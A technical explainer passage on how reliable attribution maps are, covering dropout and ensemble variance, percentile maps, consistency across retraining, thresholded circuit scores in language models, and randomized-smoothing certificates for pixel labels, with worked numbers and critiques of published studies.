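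Suppose a pixel's slope is the sum of its contributions through three units in the last hidden layer, and dropout removes each unit with probability ½. Software doubles the output of the remaining units to keep the average signal unchanged. There are eight equally likely patterns of missing units.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions through the three units | 0.07, 0.07, 0.06 | 0.3, 0.3, −0.4 |
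| Score with dropout off | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean score over the eight patterns | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Patterns with a score above 0.10 | 88% | 50% |

The two pixels look the same in an ordinary map. Dropout shows that pixel B's score is a small difference between large opposing contributions, so it depends on all three units being present.

The spread also depends on the dropout rate p. In this example, the standard deviation is √(p/(1 − p) × Σcⱼ²), where the cⱼ are the three contributions. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 divides the standard deviation by three, so the same map can look much more or less certain depending on a setting unrelated to the image.

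*Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) summarizes the maps by each pixel's mean, standard deviation and coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The number of standard deviations between the mean and the cut-off is a better guide to a pixel's label than the coefficient, which can be high even when the label is secure. For example, a pixel with a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a coefficient of 10, but its mean is 9.9 standard deviations below a cut-off of 0.10.

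They also found that guided backpropagation gave explanations with low uncertainty. This is weak evidence in its favor, because its maps depend little on the trained weights.

Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) proved in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for gradients, Integrated Gradients and the basic LRP rule in ReLU networks, the average of the maps equals the map of the averaged output, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For these methods, the mean map therefore explains the combined prediction of all the networks and may differ from the map of any one of them. The equality fails if the user takes absolute values before averaging, because slopes of opposite sign then no longer cancel.

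### Percentile maps

Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, proposed sorting each pixel's scores across the passes and making a map from a chosen percentile, to keep more of the distribution than its mean. If a pixel's 5th-percentile score is positive, its score is positive in about 95% of passes. The 2021 paper calls the 5th-percentile map the "intersection", because it keeps pixels that score positive in nearly all passes, and the 95th-percentile map the "union", because it also keeps pixels that score positive in only a few.

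Thresholding a percentile map extends the majority vote from the previous section by changing the share of passes that must exceed the cut-off. The 5th percentile requires about 95% of the passes, and the 95th percentile requires about 5%.

In one of their examples, a VGG16 network classified a photograph as "castle". Ordinary LRP gave positive scores to both the castle and a lamppost. In the 5th-percentile map, the castle's scores stayed positive but the lamppost's became negative. The table uses invented scores for such a lamppost to show how its label depends on the percentile.

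| Percentile | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the lamppost | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Important at a cut-off of 0? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Important at a cut-off of 0.10? | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The label can depend on the chosen percentile even after many passes, because each percentile converges to a different score. Extreme percentiles also take more passes to estimate precisely than the mean. For normally distributed scores, the sampling error of the 5th percentile is about 2.1 times that of the mean, so matching the mean's precision takes about 4.5 times as many passes.

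Whether a low or high percentile is better depends on the purpose. In 2020, Bykov and colleagues ran deletion tests on 1,000 MNIST digits and 300 ImageNet photographs, replacing the removed pixels with random values. The 5th and 25th percentiles identified the most important pixels better than ordinary LRP, especially among roughly the first 12% of pixels removed, but were less sensitive to moderately important pixels. The median behaved much like ordinary LRP. A low percentile is therefore more useful for finding the few most important pixels than for finding every important pixel.

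In the 2021 experiments, the researchers placed handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, so they knew which pixels should matter. They made 100 LRP maps for each of 10,000 images. The table gives the results for an ensemble of 100 networks. The AUC is the probability that a random digit pixel scores higher than a random background pixel, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Map | AUC | Share of positive scores on the digit |
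|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.16 | over 99.9% |
| Average | 0.50 | 94% |
| 95th percentile | 0.88 | 77% |
| Random scores | 0.50 | 25% |

The 5th-percentile map almost never marked the background, but its AUC was far below chance. This is probably because scores vary more on the digit than on the background, so the low percentiles of digit pixels are more negative. The same difference would raise the AUC of the 95th-percentile map, because a pixel whose scores average zero but vary widely has a high 95th percentile. The 95th-percentile map's high AUC may therefore reflect large scores of either sign rather than support for the class, and the absolute values of a single map might give an equally high AUC.

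Requiring 95% agreement can also leave a map with no positive pixels. With a Laplace approximation, the average share of positive scores on the digit was 85% for the ordinary map and 78% for the 5th-percentile map, which had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across images. The standard deviation would be almost the same if 78% of the images scored 100% and the rest scored 0%, so the 5th-percentile maps of about a fifth of the images probably had no positive pixels.

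In a test on lung tissue images, the AUC for locating cancer cells rose steadily from 0.60 at the 1st percentile to 0.72 at the 99th, compared with 0.66 for the average map. Bykov and colleagues, who ran the test, suggest high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour is a serious error, and low ones for pointing a pathologist to the most certain regions.

A more basic problem with percentile maps is that they can't show whether a network used two cues together or in different passes. Suppose the network recognizes a horse by its head in half of the passes, with scores of 1 for the head and 0 for the legs, and by its legs in the other half, with the scores reversed. The 5th percentile is 0 for both regions, so that map omits them even though every pass relied on one of them. The 95th percentile is 1 for both, and the average is ½ for both, although no pass used them together. Bykov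 and colleagues also grouped similar maps, which separates such alternatives, and found seven groups for one picture of trousers.

Agreement between passes also doesn't mean that the network is relying on legitimate evidence. In two horse photographs, cues other than the horse still scored high in the 5th-percentile maps, including a watermark that the network had learned often accompanied horses. The stable map is useful here because it shows that the fault appears in nearly all passes.

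### Does the spread measure uncertainty?

If the spread of the maps measures how uncertain an explanation is, destroying what the network learned should increase that spread. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, proposed two tests of this. One randomizes the trained weights layer by layer, and the other trains a network on shuffled labels. They applied both to a small network that predicts house prices in California. Flipout, in the table below, learns a normal distribution for each weight and draws from it in every pass.

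| Source of variation | Guided backpropagation, random weights | Guided backpropagation, shuffled labels | LIME, random weights | LIME, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Dropout | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Flipout | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| DropConnect | fail | fail | fail | fail |

They conclude that dropout and ensembles always pass, but dropout failed two of its four tests on the housing data. It passed all four on CIFAR-10 images, where they didn't test ensembles, but there a test counted as passed if the maps changed, even if their spread didn't increase. With shuffled labels, the standard-deviation map for Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.89 to the original, where 1 means identical, and they still counted this as a pass. When they randomized the weights, the standard-deviation map in their example became almost blank,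 which indicates less uncertainty rather than more.

The difference between ensembles and dropout makes sense. Training moves the members of an ensemble towards similar solutions, so randomizing their weights separately should make their maps diverge. Dropout measures variation around a single network, and a random network need not be more sensitive to missing units than a trained one. But the housing test is limited evidence for a general ranking, because the network's hidden layers had only eight units each and dropout, where used, applied only to the last layer.

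Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, interpret the same variance maps differently. In their framework, a pixel's variance shows how much it contributes to uncertainty about the prediction. This has a mathematical basis for methods whose scores sum to the output, because

variance of the output = sum of the scores' variances + sum of their covariances

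The maps keep only the variances. In the horse example, the scores sum to 1 in every pass, so the output never varies. The head and the legs each have a variance of 0.25, but the covariances cancel these variances in the output. The map would mark both regions as sources of uncertainty even though the prediction is constant.

Schiller and colleagues evaluated variance maps with eight measures on two tasks, rating wines from 11 chemical properties and classifying MNIST digits. They compared several attribution methods, including SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect on the output when it is added to different sets of other features. The table shows some of the dropout results for the wine task.

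| | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between repeated variance maps | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Cosine similarity between repeated variance maps | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Relative rank improvement | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |

The order of the features in SHAP's variance maps was essentially random from run to run, but the cosine similarity hardly reflected this. Variances are never negative, and two lists of positive numbers of similar magnitude have a high cosine similarity whatever their order. Rank correlation or top-K overlap is therefore a better check for a user who wants to flag the most uncertain features.

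The last row tests whether making a feature abnormal moves it up the uncertainty ranking. The score is (old rank − new rank) / old rank, so a move from 10th to 2nd scores 0.8 and a move from 2nd to 10th scores −4. On MNIST, the average score was between −0.14 and −0.44 for every method, although the variance maps had rank correlations of about 1 between repeated runs. Schiller and colleagues interpret the negative scores as the altered features unexpectedly becoming less important.

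However, the results should be compared with the average score for random new ranks, which is below zero because a fall can count for much more than a rise. For 11 features, that average is −0.65. SHAP's result on the wine data is therefore close to random, and LIME's is worse. The slightly negative MNIST values don't show that the altered features generally moved down, but they also aren't good evidence that the maps detected the changes.

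Schiller and colleagues also report that DropConnect did better than dropout on most measures. They applied DropConnect only to the last layer and dropout to all the fully connected layers, so the comparison may partly reflect where they added the randomness. Their two measures of whether added uncertainty reaches the map were almost uncorrelated. A variance map that does well on one measure may not do well on another, and a map that shows nothing true about the network can pass the repeatability test more easily than any of the others.

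### Averaging medical predictions

The best evidence that dropout averaging improves repeatability concerns predictions rather than attribution maps. In *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary networks with dropout networks on four medical tasks: grading knee osteoarthritis, screening for cervical cancer, estimating breast density and grading an eye disease of premature babies. They had several images of the same patient from the same visit for every task except the knee task, where they flipped each image horizontally to make a second one.

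One ordinary network gave two photographs of the same precancerous cervix scores of 0.01 and 0.98, putting them in opposite classes. Averaging over dropout passes reduced the rate at which two images of a patient got different classes by 7 percentage points on average across the classification models. The 95% limits of agreement, which describe how far apart repeated scores usually are, narrowed by 16 points. For the two-class cervical model, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 13%. About 20 passes gave nearly all of the benefit.

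The improvement was greatest near the boundaries between classes. Lemay and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers learn to avoid intermediate scores, so the score for a borderline case can jump from one extreme to the other. Averaging dropout predictions can produce an intermediate score. Models that predicted severity as a continuous number did not consistently benefit, and for the eye disease their disagreement rate rose from 16% to 47%.

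Part of the benefit came from training with dropout rather than from averaging. Networks trained with dropout were more repeatable than those trained without it, even when they made a single pass with dropout off. The figure of 20 passes does not apply to attribution maps, because a map has thousands of scores and some of them always lie near the threshold. Dropout averaging could still help maps indirectly. If the predicted class changes less often between two images, software that explains the top class will also switch classes less often.

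### What changes when the model is trained again

Dropout samples variations of one trained network, while retraining can produce a network that solves the task differently. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) repeatedly trained the same architectures on MNIST and on chest X-rays labelled for edema (excess fluid), changing the random seed, the order of the training examples or the dropout rate.

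To compare two trained models, they gave a simple classifier the SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores and trained it to identify which model each map came from. Their consistency measure is

consistency = 1 − 2 × |classifier accuracy − 0.5|

averaged over pairs of models. It is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it always identifies the model. The table gives the results for SHAP.

| Model | Task | Accuracy on the task | Consistency |
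|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94% | 0.94 |
| Two-layer convolutional network | Digits | 99% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | 99% | 0 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | 99% | 0.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 76% | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNet-121s | Chest X-rays | 81% | 0.34 |

The training data fully determine a support vector machine's boundary between classes, so retraining on the same data should give nearly the same model. Its high consistency is therefore expected and doesn't mean that its explanations are more accurate. More surprisingly, ensembles were at most slightly more consistent than single networks. The average of three or ten networks still differs from the average of another three or ten.

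But two models can have a consistency of 0 even if they relied on the same regions. If one model gave a single pixel a score 0.01 higher in every map, the classifier could identify that model perfectly even if no label flipped. The measure also ignores random disagreement. If both models produced noise from the same distribution, the classifier could only guess, and their consistency would be 1. The low values are good evidence of systematic differences between the trained networks, but they don't measure how many regions would change label.

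Top-K overlap is a more direct way to answer that question, and it was low when Ye and Farnia compared two ResNet50 networks. But those networks had trained on different photographs, so changing only the seed might have less effect.

In *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, Victor (2026) measured the effect of the seed using a much smaller dataset. It has 13 coral samples with 90,579 molecular measurements each, and the task is to identify corals under heat stress. Victor used the average size of the network's gradients to select 1,300 measurements, divided among four types of data, and compared the sets selected with different seeds using a stability index that is 0 for random selection and 1 for identical sets. For sets of equal size, this index equals the top-K overlap rescaled for chance.

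| Selection method | Different seed, same samples | Same seed, one training sample exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
| t-test | 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.73 |

The ranges cover the four types of data. Even in the best gradient result across seeds, two networks agreed on only about 21 of 325 chosen genes. The t-test, which compares the average measurement in stressed and unstressed corals, uses no random numbers, so it always scores perfectly across seeds. Its scores are lower after exchanging one sample, which shows that with so little data even a simple statistical test doesn't give a stable list.

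Victor attributes the instability of the gradient lists mainly to the random starting weights, which had barely changed in the 20 training steps before selection. The measurements with the largest gradients were therefore mostly those that happened to start with large weights. Measurements chosen at random predicted about as well. These results are a clear reason not to read such a list as a set of biological markers, but they give little evidence about networks that have trained long enough to replace their initial gradients.

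Results for larger regions are more encouraging. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) studied whether classifiers use cues linked to a person's sex when predicting something else, such as disease in a chest X-ray. Their method divides every image into regions, averages the attribution scores within each region, and ranks the regions. It then takes each region's median rank over the test set and correlates these rankings between models. They report that the correlations were stable across random seeds for photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans.

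This is consistent with the unstable pixel maps, because averaging within a region hides small shifts and taking the median over many images removes quirks that affect only a few. The stable quantity is a relationship between models over a dataset, so one patient's map might not keep its labels after retraining.

Retraining experiments also need to separate the effects of the model from those of the explanation method. Because SHAP and LIME sample randomly, an experimenter should change the model's seed while keeping the explainer's seed fixed, and then do the reverse. The explanation method must also stay the same. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, compared five explanation methods on models that predict student success and found that the methods disagreed systematically about the same students and models.

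### Noise or a real difference?

Watson and colleagues argue that the inconsistency comes from the trained models rather than the explanation methods. Their results with Integrated Gradients support this, because that method draws no random samples and depends only on the function the network computes. Retrained MNIST networks had a consistency of 0 in these results, and the chest X-ray networks had 0.17. If two networks have different Integrated Gradients maps for the same image and baseline, their functions must differ somewhere between the baseline and the image.

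It is less clear whether the difference matters. With a black baseline, the path from baseline to image consists of darkened copies of the image, few of which resemble the training data, so two networks could agree on every realistic image and still have different slopes along that path. But two equally accurate networks could also differ in a more important way. For example, one could recognize a horse by its head and the other by its legs.

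Covering the region would help tell these cases apart. If covering the head lowers one network's output from 0.9 to 0.3 and leaves the other's at 0.9, the networks respond differently to a change in the image itself. If both outputs fall by the same amount, the disagreement between the maps is less likely to mean that the networks use different evidence. Covering can create unfamiliar images too, so it is worth trying more than one way of filling the covered area.

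Ye and Farnia's advice about smoothing applies here too. Averaging the maps suits questions about the task or about a system that is itself an ensemble, but not questions about one deployed network's mistake. If 60 of 100 retrained networks mark a region as important, the chance that another retrained network will do so is probably about 60%. That isn't the chance that the deployed network used the region, because the user can examine that network directly.

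Even for questions about the task, an average can mislead when the networks fall into distinct groups. If half of the networks use the head and half use the legs, the average makes each region appear to have a moderate effect, which is not true of any network in the set. Reporting the split would be more accurate. When all the scores form one cluster near the cut-off, the disagreement is mostly an effect of thresholding, and averaging or abstaining is sensible.

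### Thresholded scores inside a language model

Attribution scores can also label the internal parts of a model. Researchers who study language models look for circuits, which are small sets of connected components that carry out a particular task. One method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), compares a prompt with a contrasting one, such as the same sentence with a different name. For a connection from component u to component v, it estimates how the output would change if the connection carried u's signal from the contrasting prompt:

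score ≈ (change in u's signal) · (average gradient with respect to v's input)

The method averages the gradient over steps between the two prompts, as Integrated Gradients does between a baseline and an image. The user then averages each connection's score over many prompts and keeps the connections with the highest scores, so the threshold rule determines which components belong to the circuit.

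Repeating the calculation with the same model and prompts gives the same scores, up to rounding. The variation comes from the choice of prompts. If a connection's score has a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts, its average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.01. A connection whose true average is 0.01 above the cut-off would then be left out of the circuit in about 16% of samples of 100 prompts.

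A flipped connection can do more damage than a flipped pixel. If a circuit runs from the input through components A and B to the output, and the connection between A and B is lost, the remaining connections cannot carry the signal. A user can estimate this risk by repeatedly drawing prompts from the original set with replacement, rebuilding the circuit each time, and recording how often each connection and each complete path appears.

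## Proofs that a label will not change within a given distance

An attack proves that a map is unstable by finding one nearby image that changes it. A failed attack is only weak evidence of stability, because a better search might succeed. A certificate is a proof, usually with a stated probability, that no image within a given distance of the original can change a pixel's label or push the top-K overlap below a given number. The distance is normally Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

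One approach for the plain gradient map of a ReLU network is to measure the input's distance to the edge of its linear piece, within which the gradient is constant. Levine and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Lee and colleagues. In the two-ReLU network f = ReLU(x₁) + 3 × ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the input (0.500, 0.499) lies 0.0007 from the edge, so no smaller change can alter its map. A network with millions of ReLUs has far more edges, and the nearest one is probably very close to any image, even if crossing it would change hardly any labels. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the nearest edge.

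### Randomized smoothing

The technique works with any rule that gives an input a label. It makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, applies the rule to each copy, and records how often each label comes up. For one pixel of an attribution map, the result is its vote share v, and the smoothed label is the majority label.

The vote share can't change quickly as the input moves. Suppose that v = 0.80 and that the label depends on which side of a flat boundary the noisy copy falls. The boundary must then be 0.84σ from the input, because Φ(0.84) = 0.80. If the input moves 0.2σ straight towards the boundary, 0.64σ remains and the vote share drops to Φ(0.64) = 0.74. A flat boundary perpendicular to the move is the worst possible case, so a differently shaped region that contains 80% of the noisy copies loses no more than this.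 For any image at distance R from the original,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − R/σ) ≤ new vote share ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + R/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The table gives the lower limit.

| Vote share at the original image | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible share at R = 0.2σ | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| At R = 0.67σ | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
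| At R = σ | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The majority label is guaranteed not to change as long as the lower limit stays above ½, which holds within a distance of R = σ × Φ⁻¹(v). In the two-ReLU network with σ = 0.1, a top-1 rule picks x₁ in 92% of the noisy copies of (0.5, 0.3). The formula gives R = 0.141, which is exactly the distance at which the label changes, because there is effectively one flat boundary. With curved or multiple boundaries, the true distance is usually larger than the guaranteed one.

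The proof holds for any network and any attribution method, including methods that use random numbers, such as RISE. Levine and colleagues extended the inequality from labels to any score between 0 and 1 by treating a score of 0.3, for example, as a label that equals 1 with probability 0.3.

### A guaranteed top-K overlap

To guarantee an overlap, one has to show that some pixels stay ahead of others. In the worst case, the higher pixel's score falls while the lower one's rises, so the allowance for the move doubles. A pixel with smoothed score v stays ahead of a pixel with smoothed score w if

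w ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − 2R/σ)

For v = 0.80 and R/σ = 0.2, the right-hand side is Φ(0.84 − 0.40) = 0.67. The pixel at 0.80 could fall to 0.74, and a pixel at 0.67 could rise to 0.74, so the pixel at 0.80 still ranks above any pixel that starts below about 0.67.

Levine and colleagues use these comparisons to show that if the pixel ranked i stays ahead of the pixel ranked 2K − i, at least i of the top K pixels remain in the top K. For K = 10 and i = 8, the condition compares the 8th pixel with the 12th. If fewer than eight of the original top 10 remained, at least three pixels would have entered from rank 11 or below, so at least one of them would have originally ranked 13th or lower. But the first eight pixels all stay ahead of that pixel, so they must also be in the new top 10, which is a contradiction. With the numbers above, vote shares of 0.80 for the 8th pixel and 0.65 for the 12th would therefore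 guarantee an overlap of at least 80%.

In practice, the user has only a finite number of noisy copies, and each average can be wrong by the sampling limit c from the section on averaging. The condition must allow for an error in both scores:

w ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(v − c) − 2R/σ) − c

With 50 copies (c = 0.395), the two scores must differ by at least 0.79 even for a tiny change to the image, so a pixel with a score of 1 can be proven to stay ahead only of pixels below 0.21. With 8,192 copies (c = 0.031), the pixel with a score of 0.80 is certain to stay ahead of pixels below 0.60. With unlimited copies, that limit would be 0.67.

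The bounds for ordinary SmoothGrad guaranteed almost nothing, even with 8,192 copies. For the squared form, the best guaranteed overlap was about 0.02%, or roughly 7 of the 30,000 highest-scoring pixel values. The likely cause is that Levine and colleagues scaled the scores to between 0 and 1 by dividing each map by its largest score, so a few extreme slopes pushed almost all the other scores close to zero. At R/σ = 0.2, a pixel needs an average score above 0.10 before the condition can show that it outranks even a pixel that always scores zero.

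Sparsified SmoothGrad removes these extremes by thresholding each pass before averaging. Each pixel's average is then the share of passes in which it met the threshold, so the averages can spread over the whole range however large the largest slope is. Levine and colleagues obtained useful bounds with this method for ResNet-50 on 64 ImageNet photographs, with R = 0.03 and pixel values from 0 to 1. Their relaxed version did almost as well, but when it no longer set the top 1% of scores to 1, its bounds again guaranteed almost nothing, which supports the explanation that the extreme scores were the problem.

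They also prove a result that needs only a pixel's median rank. Suppose a pixel is in the top 10% in at least half of the passes, so its vote share is at least 0.5. Vote shares average 0.10 across all pixels, so only a limited fraction of pixels can have high ones. At R/σ = 0.2, the pixel stays ahead of every pixel with a vote share below Φ(−0.4) = 0.34, and at most 0.10/0.34 = 29% of pixels can exceed that. The pixel therefore remains in the top 29% for every image within the distance, or in the top 35% after allowing for sampling error with 8,192 copies. This is a weak guarantee, because a pixel that was in the top 10% in half of the passes could still end up well outside the top 10%.

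These guarantees compare the sampled map of the original image with the map that unlimited passes would give for the changed image. If the user samples both maps, the second adds its own sampling error. The guaranteed overlap can also be much lower than the measured overlap, as it was when Levine and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with large changes.

Anani and colleagues mention two later improvements. Liu and colleagues tightened the bound with Rényi differential privacy, which measures how much a change in the input can alter the distribution of a random output. They also extended the bound to other ways of measuring distance. Chen and colleagues, in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), proved bounds on the "thickness" of a ranking, meaning how stable the order of its top features is. Both results still describe the whole image, so a user who is guaranteed an overlap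 of 80% doesn't know which pixels belong to the 80%.

### Certified labels for single pixels

Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately. They noticed that a thresholded attribution map has the same form as the output of a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a class such as "road" or "car". This let them use a method that Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, had developed for segmentation:

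1. Make n noisy copies of the image and compute an attribution map for each.
2. In each map, label the top K% of pixels important and the rest unimportant.
3. For each pixel, test whether the vote share of either label exceeds a bar b, which is at least 0.5.
4. If it does, certify that label. Otherwise abstain, giving the pixel no label.

The guaranteed distance is the same for every certified pixel:

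R = σ × Φ⁻¹(b)

With their usual settings of σ = 0.15 and b = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10. A move of this length can reduce a vote share from 0.75 to 0.50 but no further, so the majority label stays the same. The method compares a pixel's vote share with a fixed number instead of another pixel's share, so it needs only one allowance for the move, rather than the two in Levine and colleagues' condition.

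This argument rules out a certified pixel changing from "important" to "unimportant", or the reverse, but the method could still abstain on the changed image. For example, a vote share of 0.76 can fall to about 0.52, which is below the threshold of 0.75. The theorem, as Anani and colleagues quote it, is therefore stronger than the argument supports, because it states that the output for a certified pixel, including the option of abstaining, is identical for every image within the distance.

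The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed map. If a pixel is in the top K% for the original image but drops out in 97 of 100 noisy copies, the method certifies it as unimportant. That label is correct for the smoothed map, but the original map could still change completely within the same distance.

### How many passes must agree

Anani and colleagues use 100 passes and allow a total error probability of 0.001. For a single pixel, certification then requires at least 89 agreeing votes, because a pixel with a true vote share of 0.75 would get 89 or more with a probability of 0.0004. A pixel with 76 agreeing votes can't be certified, because its true share could easily be below 0.75.

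But a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and with a 0.0004 chance of error in each test, about 20 pixels could wrongly receive a certificate. Fischer and colleagues therefore correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of pixels, which gives 0.00000002 per pixel and raises the requirement to 96 votes. Holm's correction, which they used for their main results, becomes more lenient as more pixels pass. Here it would accept 95 votes only if at least 83% of pixels had 96 or more. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024), an earlier paper by Anani's group, uses Bonferroni's. Anani and colleagues do not state which correction they applied to attribution maps, but either gives almost the same requirement.

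More passes would bring the requirement closer to the bar itself.

| Number of passes | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement needed for one pixel alone | 89% | 79% | 76% |
| Agreement needed with Bonferroni's correction | 96% | 82% | 77% |

When a certified map is based on 100 passes, its gray "abstain" areas are only weak evidence that the labels there are unstable. A pixel with a true vote share of 0.90 has a secure majority label, and that share would justify a guaranteed distance of 0.19, almost twice the stated one. Yet the pixel has only a 2% chance of getting the 96 votes out of 100 needed to avoid abstention.

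Certification is a threshold rule, so its result can also flip between runs for pixels near the cut-off. A pixel with a true vote share of 0.95 gets 96 or more votes in 44% of runs, so two runs would disagree almost half of the time about whether to certify it. These flips are less harmful than flips from one label to another because the pixel only switches between having a label and having none.

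Raising the required share b increases the guaranteed distance but can make certification impossible. Anani and colleagues found that no method certified any pixels at b = 0.95 and concluded that this setting needs more samples. A pixel with a true share of 0.95 gets 100 votes out of 100 with probability 0.006, which exceeds the permitted error of 0.001, so even a unanimous vote can't certify a pixel at this setting. With Bonferroni's correction, b = 0.95 would take at least 346 unanimous passes.

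Users of coarse methods can certify fewer labels. Enlarging a ResNet's 7 × 7 final grid to 50,176 pixels doesn't add information, so they can certify the labels of the 49 cells instead, which would lower the requirement from 96 votes to 92.

### How small the guaranteed distance is

A distance of 0.10 sounds substantial when pixel values run from 0 to 1, but it has to cover the change to the whole image. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. If all of them change equally, each can change by

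0.10 / √150,528 ≈ 0.00026

or about 0.07 of one brightness level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Stored images have whole brightness levels, so it is more realistic to ask how many pixel values can change by one level. The answer is about 650, or 0.4% of them. For Levine and colleagues' distance of 0.03, it is 58.

Anani and colleagues do not state the scale of their pixel values. A range from 0 to 1 seems plausible, because σ = 0.15 would then be a typical SmoothGrad noise level. If they instead added the noise after the usual ImageNet preprocessing, which divides pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.225, the guaranteed distance would be less than a quarter as large on the 0 to 1 scale.

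In either case, the guarantee covers far smaller changes than the published attacks that motivated it. Ghorbani and colleagues let every pixel value change by 8 levels out of 255, which is a distance of about 12, over 100 times the certified distance. Ordinary camera noise also exceeds the certified distance, since noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level moves an image by about 1.5. A larger certified distance requires either a higher bar or more noise. Anani and colleagues also tested R = 0.17 and R = 0.22, which at the same bar require noise of about 0.25 and 0.33. Most methods certified fewer pixels at those distances.

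### Twelve methods compared

The comparison covers 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers (four convolutional networks and one vision transformer). It uses 100 photographs that two of the networks classified with high confidence, so the results may be better than for typical images. Each method was used to make maps at the input layer, where every pixel gets its own score, and at the final layer, where a coarse grid of scores is enlarged to the size of the image.

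The main measure is the certified share, the percentage of pixels that receive either label. The localization test uses a 2 × 2 grid of four photographs from different classes and measures what share of the pixels certified as important for one class lie in the correct quarter. Chance level is 25%. The table summarizes the results for ResNet-18. The activation-based methods are Grad-CAM and four related methods that also weight feature maps.

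| Method | Certified share, input layer | Localization, input layer | Certified share, final layer | Localization, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | highest | good | high | good |
| LRP | second highest | good | higher than at input | good |
| Occlusion | low | good | high | good |
| Input gradient | near zero | good | among the highest | near chance |
| Guided backpropagation | near zero | poor | among the highest | near chance |
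| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | near zero | good | higher than at input | good |
| Activation-based methods | low | below chance | higher than at input | good |

RISE and LRP had the best overall balance. When Anani and colleagues deleted the pixels certified as important, the network's confidence also fell most steeply for these two methods at the input layer, which is evidence of their faithfulness. RISE did well on the transformer too, but the researchers could not readily extend LRP to it.

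They attribute RISE's advantage over occlusion to random masking, but RISE's coarser grid could explain part of it. Its 6 × 6 cells were each about 37 pixels wide, while the occlusion patch was 16 pixels wide, and larger cells make neighbouring pixels share their scores. RISE also takes a lot of computation. Each map took 6,000 masks, so certifying one image with 100 noisy copies took 600,000 runs of the network.

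LRP did well in the certification experiments, although Kamath and colleagues found that random noise left only 10% of its top 1,000 pixels in place. The two studies used very different thresholds. The top 1,000 pixels are 2% of an image, while the certification experiments used K = 50% by default. It is much easier to determine whether a pixel is in the top half than whether it is in the top 2%. The LRP rules may also have differed. For most convolutional layers, Anani and colleagues used a rule that counts only positive contributions, which avoids the large opposing shares that arise when contributions nearly cancel.

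The gradient results at the final layer show that a map can have a large certified share and do well on a deletion test without locating the object. Gradients and guided backpropagation gave almost the same grid-like pattern there for every image, which Anani and colleagues attribute to max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small block. A fixed pattern is easy to certify but contains no information about where the object is. Deleting the pixels it marked still lowered the network's confidence sharply, probably because the deletions left a grid of holes that disrupted the image.

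At the input layer, the gradient had the opposite combination, with good localization but almost no certified pixels. The localization score does not depend on how many pixels a method certifies, so a method that certified a single important pixel would score 100% if that pixel lay in the correct quarter. The gradient's good scores therefore describe only its few certified pixels, which are of little use to someone who needs labels for most of the image.

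### Why unimportant pixels count

The certified share includes pixels that are reliably unimportant, and at a low K these make up most of the image. A method that certified 85% of the pixels as unimportant and none as important at K = 5% would have a certified share of 85%, but it would not show the user which pixels matter. Anani and colleagues found that lowering K shifted the certified pixels from important to unimportant, and they plot the two groups separately.

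Maps of pure noise show how misleading the combined number can be. If every pass ranks the pixels at random, each pixel is unimportant in 95% of passes at K = 5% and in 90% at K = 10%. Both are above the bar of 0.75, so with enough passes the method would certify every pixel as unimportant. With 100 passes and a requirement of 96 votes, it would certify about 44% of pixels at K = 5% and 2% at K = 10%.

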